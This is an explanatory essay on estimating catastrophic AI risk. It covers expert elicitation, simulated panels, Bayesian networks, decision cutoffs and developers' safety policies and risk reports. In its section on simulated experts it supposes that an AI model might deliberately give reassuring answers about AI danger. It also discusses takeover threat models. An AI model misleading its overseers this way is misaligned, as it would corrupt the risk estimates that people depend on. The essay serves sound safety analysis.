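In an example with invented numbers, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is 20 × 10 × 0.03 × $2 million, or $12 million a year. If writing the malware is one stage of the attack and AI raises that stage's chance of success from 25% to 35%, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.4 to $16.8 million, everything else being equal. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, it rises to $33.6 million. A benchmark score is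 much better evidence about the change in the success rate than about the change in the number of attempts.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to biology, converting capability test results into risk estimates.

### The Cybench pilot

The estimate depends mostly on the fifth step, which SaferAI first tried on a single stage of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware once it had got into a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI.

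The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, the benchmark of hacking-competition problems. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest task their AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to answer, discuss and answer again.

The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that had saturated Cybench. These ranges come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the analysts excluded two of them for misunderstanding what they were being asked. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had led them to raise their answer each time.

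The experts worked in two groups, which interpreted the benchmark differently. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard problems. Group B thought that solving competition problems proved little, because they are neat and isolated while real malware has to deal with many things at once. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of Group A gave final estimates of 55% or 60%, and the two in Group B gave 33%.

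The discussion seems to have widened this gap. One member of Group A first answered 40%, not far from Group B's 32% and 35%, then moved to 55% after hearing from colleagues at 55% and 60%. In such a small study this could be chance, but it is a reason to mix the groups between rounds, or at least to keep everyone's first answers.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the largest uncertainty may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from having too few, and that building more hacking competitions won't help. This conclusion has become more important because the best Cybench score reached 82% by the end of 2025, which puts current models near the top of the scale, where the two groups disagreed most.

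Turning a model's real score into the "hardest task" it can solve takes another assumption. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a published result that left out 5 of Cybench's 42 tasks. It counted those five as failures, which gave 20 out of 42, or 48%, and then assumed that the model could solve the easiest 48% of tasks. It calls counting the untried tasks as failures conservative, but doing so lowers the estimate of risk, which is less cautious for safety. Assuming that the model could solve the easiest tasks is doubtful because people and models struggle with different tasks.

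### Simulated panels and the final calculation

A full scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using an AI model in their place. The model plays five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies. In each role it analyses the benchmark task, sets out a plausible range, checks for over- and underconfidence and gives an estimate. Murray and colleagues then average the five estimates with equal weight.

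The simulated experts behaved sensibly in several tests. Their risk estimates rose with task difficulty, and their estimates from two different hacking benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Their reasoning and trends also closely matched those of one of two human groups, but the human groups disagreed, so this match doesn't show that the estimates are right. Five roles played by one model will also tend to share that model's blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

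The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's range for each quantity. In each of thousands of runs, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a random value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the yearly damage. The results show how likely each level of damage is, given what the experts believe.

Using only one expert in each run affects the estimate. Suppose one expert gives two stages an 80% chance each and another gives both 20%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging the experts at each stage first gives 50% for each stage and 25% for both, but this ignores that an expert who is worried about one stage tends to be worried about the other.

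The simulation treats most quantities as independent when they aren't. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, which their models don't account for. They also warn that the ranges cover uncertainty about average values and not the full spread of outcomes, so the method probably underestimates risks that come mostly from rare, enormous events, which would include a takeover.

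### Would it be better just to ask?

One critic of SaferAI's method thinks experts would be more accurate if someone showed them the AI model, told them everything it could do and asked them to estimate the yearly damage. An expert can allow for attackers multiplying when attacks are profitable, companies improving their defences as losses mount, and governments stepping in if the damage grows too large. A risk model made of fixed stages leaves out these responses, any of which could change the estimate more than all the stages combined.

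SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. They also point to a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites several older studies in which breaking a question up improved the answers. Experts asked for one total may also be picturing quite different attacks. The researchers concede that they haven't compared the two approaches and don't know whether the gain from narrower questions remains once the answers are multiplied together.

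Another argument for estimating each stage separately is that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The critic replies, with good reason, that experts who agree on every stage but still disagree about the total must disagree about how the stages fit together, and that the organiser has settled that dispute for them by choosing the model. SaferAI answers that some disagreement about totals arises only because people imagine different scenarios, which a narrow question prevents.

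The critic's case on accuracy seems stronger for takeover, because the reactions of companies and governments may decide the outcome. The model is more useful for finding out where the risk comes from. An analyst can use both methods with little extra work by asking people to estimate the total risk before showing them the model's result. SaferAI hopes to use direct estimates in a similar way, to find where its models are unrealistic.

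### What has to change for takeover

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for loss of control, but they note that such scenarios lack a meaningful baseline. People committed cybercrime before AI, so a modeller can ask how much AI adds. An AI takeover can't happen without AI, so its baseline is zero, and experts have to estimate the probability directly rather than as a multiple of a past rate.

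The other quantities also need replacing. The attacker is now the AI system, so the number of criminal groups becomes the number of copies of a model that people run with enough access to do damage. Attempts per year becomes the model's propensity to make an attempt. The evidence on propensity is a few strange incidents and some simulations that models may have realised were not real. The probability of a takeover by a stated date is a better output than damage in dollars per year, which makes little sense for something that could happen only once.

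Modellers of cyberattacks can also draw on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods real attackers use. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no equivalent, and with no past cases it is hard to know how much of the risk a list of scenarios covers. Participants in their workshop suggested that many current models may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound that is already above the limit can justify stopping, but no lower bound can justify going ahead.

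Panels of simulated experts also become harder to defend. An AI model asked about the danger from AI systems might have learned to give reassuring answers, and a capable one might do so deliberately. A developer could use simulated experts to find gaps in a draft, but shouldn't include their numbers in the final estimate.

SaferAI itself now plans a more qualitative approach to loss of control, but writing down each stage and which test bears on it, as in the six steps, still seems worthwhile. The workshop's participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions. If three models give different estimates of the risk but the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, the developer has some evidence for prioritising that safeguard, and the modellers can look for the assumption that explains the different estimates.

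### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. When someone enters a new observation, such as a test result, software recalculates the probabilities of the nodes connected to it.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to set and monitor risk thresholds. They object that current thresholds classify a model as either having a dangerous ability or not, and that words such as "meaningful" leave evaluators to decide where the line falls. A network gives a probability that a developer can compare with a stated limit and monitor for increases.

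An analyst can also combine expert opinion with data by giving the expert's estimate the weight of a certain number of imaginary observations, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 10% and the analyst treats this as worth 20 cases, or 2 successes in 20. If 30 real trials then produce 9 successes, the combined estimate is 11 out of 50, or 22%. If the analyst had treated the opinion as worth 200 cases, the combined estimate would be 29 out of 230, or 13%. The choice of weight is a judgment, but readers can see it and try a different one.

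The usual kind of network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The number of probabilities it needs also grows quickly. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024. Nobody can check a network against catastrophes that haven't happened, but Jackson and colleagues suggest a partial check, which is to give the network only what people knew before a real incident and see whether it would have predicted the incident.

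### A worked example

A network with four nodes can show how the evidence about one model combines. The nodes are whether the model is above a capability threshold, whether the testers drew out its full ability, its benchmark scores, and the red-team result. The first node affects both the benchmark scores and the red-team result, while the second affects only the red-team result. All the numbers in this example are invented.

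The calculation uses odds, because Bayes' rule then needs only multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

1. The panel says there is a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold. The odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053.
2. The model has saturated the relevant benchmarks. The analyst gives this a likelihood ratio of 2, perhaps because every model above the threshold would do so and about half of similar models below it would too. The odds double to 0.105, a probability of 9.5%.
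3. A red team makes 20 attempts at a dangerous task and all of them fail. If the model is above the threshold and the testers drew out its full ability, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, so the chance of 20 failures is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. If they didn't draw it out, assume that every attempt fails.
4. The analyst thinks it 70% likely that the testers drew out the model's full ability. For a model above the threshold, the chance of seeing no success is then 0.7 × 0.012 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.308.
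5. For a model below the threshold, the chance of seeing no success is 0.98, which leaves a little room for a fluke. The likelihood ratio is 0.308 ÷ 0.98, or 0.314.
6. The final odds are 0.105 × 0.314, or 0.033, a probability of 3.2%.

If the analyst thinks full elicitation is only 30% likely, the chance of seeing no success from a model above the threshold rises to 0.703, and the final answer is 7.0%. The same red-team failures cut the 9.5% probability by about two thirds if the analyst thinks full elicitation is 70% likely, but by about a quarter if the analyst thinks it is 30% likely.

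These are probabilities that the model has the ability, not that a takeover will happen.

### What the panel had already seen

The calculation assumes that the panel gave its 5% estimate without considering the test results. But most AI experts will have read the benchmark scores before anyone asks them for an estimate. If the panel did take the scores into account, the second step counts them again, and removing that step lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.6%.

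The red-team result raises the same problem. If the experts knew about both kinds of evidence, their 5% estimate already accounts for both, and the analyst should leave it unchanged.

| What the panel's 5% already included | Correct final answer |
|---|---|
| Neither result | 3.2% |
| The benchmark scores | 1.6% |
| The red-team failures | 9.5% |
| Both | 5% |

The highest answer is six times the lowest, and the only difference is what the experts had read. Counting evidence twice can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on what the evidence shows. The analyst therefore has to record what each panelist knew when giving an estimate. Asking experts to forget a score they have already seen probably won't work well. It is safer to ask them for likelihood ratios, or to assume their estimate already includes everything published by that date and update it only on newer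 results.

### Dependence and sensitivity

A related mistake is to treat several results as separate evidence when they have a common cause. Suppose the model has saturated three benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the results are independent, together they multiply the odds by eight and raise the panel's estimate from 5% to 30%. If all three benchmarks measure the same coding skill, the first raises the estimate to 9.5% and the other two add nothing.

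With red-team tests, the same mistake makes a model look safer. Suppose the team runs three sets of 20 attempts and the model fails them all. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios of 0.314 takes the final answer down to 0.3%. But the same people ran all three sets with the same tools, so if they failed to draw out the model's ability in one, they probably failed in the others. If weak elicitation affects all three sets or none, the answer stays at 3.2%. A network handles this correctly if a single elicitation node has arrows to all three results.

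The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Number changed | Lower value | Answer | Higher value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's starting probability (5%) | 1% | 0.6% | 20% | 13.6% |
| Likelihood ratio for the benchmarks (2) | 1 | 1.6% | 4 | 6.2% |
| Chance of full elicitation (70%) | 30% | 7.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Success rate per attempt if fully drawn out (20%) | 5% | 5.6% | 50% | 3.1% |
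| Number of failed attempts (20) | 5 | 5.4% | 200 | 3.1% |

Ten times as many failed attempts would hardly change the estimate, because after 20 failures the main remaining worry is that the testers are using the wrong methods. The panel's starting figure matters most over these ranges, which is a reason to take care with the panel. Elicitation matters second most, and it matters more as a risk model grows because it affects every test at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if risk models explicitly included the chance of under-elicitation, it would have a larger effect than any other number in them.

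The analyst can also use the network to decide what to investigate next. Suppose an audit could establish for certain whether the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. The probability that the model is above the threshold would fall from 3.2% to 0.1% if they had, and rise to 9.7% if they hadn't. No real audit is that conclusive, but the analyst would learn far more from a fairly good one than from another 180 attempts with the same tools.

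## Deciding and reporting

If a board hears there is a 3.2% chance that its model is above a capability threshold, it still has to decide whether that justifies paying for a safeguard. The answer depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cutoff

Call the probability that the model is above the threshold p, the cost of the safeguard C and the loss it would avert L. The developer pays C whether or not the model is above the threshold, but the safeguard averts L only if it is. On average, the safeguard is worth adopting when:

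p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If the loss is 50 times the cost, the cutoff is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The worked estimate of 3.2% is above that, and so is the 7.0% that came from doubting the testers' elicitation. But if the panelists had already seen the benchmark scores when they answered, the estimate is 1.6%, which is below the cutoff. The board's decision therefore depends on whether they had seen them.

L is much smaller than the damage a takeover would do. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a capable model would use the ability, a 25% chance that catastrophe would follow if it did, and a 50% chance that the safeguard would prevent it. L is then 0.25% of the damage. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, a 2% cutoff is right only if the board values the damage at $40 trillion. To set a cutoff for capability, the board also has to estimate how likely a capable model is to use the ability. If that chance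 is 0.2% instead of 2%, the cutoff for the same damage rises to 20%.

The developer pays all of C but would bear only part of L. If it counts a tenth of the loss, its cutoff also rises from 2% to 20%. The same happens if it expects competitors to cause nine-tenths of the harm whatever it does. When every developer reasons this way, none adopts the safeguard, even if they would all be better off adopting it together.

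Sometimes it is better to find out more before deciding. In the worked example, a perfect audit of the testers' methods would have a 32% chance of finding poor elicitation, and the board would adopt the safeguard only if it did. The average cost, including the small risk that remains if the audit finds nothing wrong, would be 36% of the safeguard's price. The audit is therefore worth up to 64% of that price, as long as the model stays out of use until the result arrives.

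### Four decision rules

The cutoff is only as useful as the probability estimate the board compares with it, so a board that doubts its estimate may prefer a more cautious rule. Suppose a developer has four sources of evidence about each model: benchmarks, red-team tests, a staff survey and a search for incidents. Each source independently raises an alarm for 60% of models above the threshold and 20% of models below it. The analyst's best estimate is that 0.5% of such models are above the threshold, with an upper bound of 2%.

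Each alarm triples the odds, and each quiet source halves them. Starting from the best estimate of 0.5%, two alarms among the four sources raise the probability to 1.1%, and three raise it to 6.4%. A board that uses this estimate and a 2% cutoff would wait for three alarms. Starting from the upper bound, two alarms are enough, because they raise the probability to 4.4%. A board might instead require a probability below, say, 0.1% to rule the ability out. These sources could never meet that standard starting from the upper bound, because the probability is still 0.13% when all four are quiet.

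The last two columns count the safeguards adopted per 1,000 models and add 50 for each model above the threshold that the rule misses.

| Rule | Alarms needed | False alarms among models below | Misses among models above | Cost if 0.5% are above | Cost if 2% are above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best estimate | 3 | 3% | 52% | 161 | 561 |
| Act on the upper bound | 2 | 18% | 18% | 229 | 373 |
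| Act on any one alarm | 1 | 59% | 3% | 599 | 624 |
| Act unless the ability is ruled out | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Acting on the best estimate gives the lowest loss if that estimate is right, but it misses half of the dangerous models. Acting on the upper bound increases the loss by 68 if the best estimate is right and reduces it by 188 if the upper bound is right. It is the better choice if there is more than about a 27% chance that the upper bound is the true figure.

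Acting unless the ability is ruled out looks wasteful at the loss assumed here, but it would have the lowest total loss of the four rules if each miss were as great a loss as 1,000 safeguards and 2% of models were above the threshold. Its total would be equivalent to 1,000 safeguards, compared with 1,110 for acting on any one alarm and almost 3,800 for acting on the upper bound.

A rule of acting on any one alarm would miss 3% of dangerous models if the sources fail independently. If weak elicitation made them all fail together, the rule would miss 40%.

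Some preparations are worth making under any of these rules. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated possible government responses to AI crises across a range of scenarios, without giving the scenarios probabilities, and then ranked the responses under several decision rules. One rule favoured responses that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another was based only on the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that finding holds up, a government could start on both before it agrees on how likely a crisis is. The finding is tentative because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 responses and did the rating themselves.

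### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed these protections, but its policy at the time required them unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold (the fourth rule in the table). Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

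The protections included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model without anyone noticing. The filters need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so it could at least partly undo its response to a false alarm.

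Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. It gave one of its GPT-5 models the same rating for the same reason. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards.

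A precautionary rating protects people only if the safeguards that come with it work. A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that OpenAI's security standard for "High" models is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim that OpenAI had met it.

Both companies could be cautious because the safeguards were affordable and didn't stop them from releasing the models. Anthropic later described its costs as reasonable. These cases show that developers will act on weak evidence when C is small, but they don't show what developers would do if the safeguard were a long halt in development.

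### From fixed thresholds to risk reports

That harder case was one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. The February 2026 version dropped that language. It turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. In return, the company committed to publishing an overall risk assessment every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it grades itself.

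Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't settle the question either, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A company in that zone can add its own safeguards, but it has little evidence to persuade competitors or governments to do the same.

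The other main argument concerns the problem of competitors in the cutoff formula. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the pause may avert little harm and could leave the least careful companies in the lead.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published with the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that declaring a threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or even a pause. The old policy therefore gave the company a reason not to declare it. In the formula, the people estimating p worked for the company that would bear C.

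Williams and Freund also set out the case against the change. Without a commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and if it reports high risk, that will attract less attention than a pause would. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

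The rewrite also changed the burden of proof. Under the old rule, uncertainty about a model was enough to require stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research counts as met only if the company determines that it is. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved doubted it. The models would have been treated as having the ability under a rule that required Anthropic to rule it out, but not under one based on the best estimate.

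The incentive argument gained some support in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic would have had much more to lose by declaring this under a policy that might have required a pause. But the declaration appeared in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. It is also unclear whether the declaration triggers the policy's outside review. Anthropic must obtain one if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the declaration wasn't about any existing model.

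The new approach should produce more honest estimates, but under the old one developers committed more firmly to what would follow from those estimates. A developer could have both if someone else, such as a regulator, set the consequences in advance for every company.

### How long a result lasts

A result has to stay valid until the next test is complete and any new safeguards are in place. If the ability doubles every d months and that whole period lasts t months, the alarm has to go off early:

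alert level = threshold ÷ 2^(t ÷ d)

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours at 80% success. Running and reviewing the tests takes one month, and adding safeguards takes two.

| Months between tests | Total months (t) | Alert level if horizons double every four months | Alert level if they double every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 | 6 | 14 hours | 5 hours |
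| 6 | 9 | 8.4 hours | 1.8 hours |

The best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so a developer that tested twice a year and expected the faster pace should have been adding safeguards by then. If the safeguards were prepared in advance and ready to switch on, a developer that tested every three months and expected the slower pace could wait until the horizon reached 20 hours instead of 14. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it began work on the stronger protections before it had to make a decision about Opus 4.

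Anthropic's early policy called for tests to leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the baseline rate the current policy gives as an example, that buffer lasts about ten months. At double the pace, it lasts five. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise buffer. One set of its tests also hadn't been designed to establish the buffer.

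At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It had finished its latest tests three days late and used the extra time to improve elicitation. Testing less often in exchange for better tests was reasonable when progress was slower. If AI is now improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, six months now brings as much progress as a year did. Across the range Mowshowitz reports for that estimate, it could bring between eight and 18 months' worth.

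Tests on a fixed schedule can also miss a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic now promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination, so a slow internal assessment would delay the analysis.

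A developer can also gain time by delaying its next model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to develop new protections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. This is some evidence that a company may slow down without a binding commitment. But six weeks is a small margin, since time horizons that double every four months grow by about 30% in that time.

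### What the law asks for

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both call for assessments of catastrophic or systemic risk. Developers who sign the Code agree to estimate systemic risks and model how they could lead to harm, using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. SB 53 also leaves most details of method unspecified. According to Williams and Freund, SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the Code calls for "Safety and Security Reports" with broadly the same kind of information as Anthropic's risk reports.

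Developers can therefore meet these duties with very different methods, so two compliant assessments may not be comparable. Until regulators choose a method, each report should state which one the developer used and why.

### What to put in the report

A report should give the exact figure next to the verdict, because a reader who sees only which side of the line an estimate falls on can't tell a narrow result from a comfortable one. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

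Outside reviews need the same detail because their terms vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its October assessment, but Anthropic redacted much of it. Readers can therefore check more of the first review, although its reviewers had less information. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the company's sabotage assessment, which might catch mistakes but can't count as independent.

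Anthropic's policy has useful rules for choosing reviewers, who must know how tests can mislead, have no financial interest in the company, and not depend on its approval for their income or reputation. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so some of them could object if the public version left out something important.

The template below is filled in for an invented model, using the worked estimate.

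| Part | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The ability, date, tools and defences, in terms that evidence could settle | Was Model X above our sabotage threshold on December 1, with the access our staff give it? |
| Estimate | A best estimate and a range | 3.2%, with a range of 1.6% to 7.0% |
| Evidence by source | Each result, how testers obtained it, how much it moved the estimate and whether the panel had already seen it | Saturated benchmarks doubled the odds. Twenty failed red-team attempts cut them by about two-thirds. The panel says it had seen neither. |
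| Dissent | Each camp's estimate and reasons, with missing answers shown separately | Two of nine panelists said 15% because they distrusted the testers' tools. One did not answer. |
| Assumptions that would change the answer | Each assumption that could move the estimate across the cutoff | If the panel had in fact seen the benchmark scores, the estimate would be 1.6% and we would not adopt the safeguard. |
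| Decision | The safeguard's cost, the loss averted, the decision rule and who decided | The loss is 50 times the cost, so the cutoff is 2%. The board acted on the best estimate and adopted the safeguard. |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the report, what they saw, what the developer could remove and whether it did | One reviewer with no financial interest saw the full report. We could redact the review but removed nothing. |
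| Expiry date | A date, and any events that would end the report's validity sooner | March 1, or earlier if we deploy a new model or better tools |
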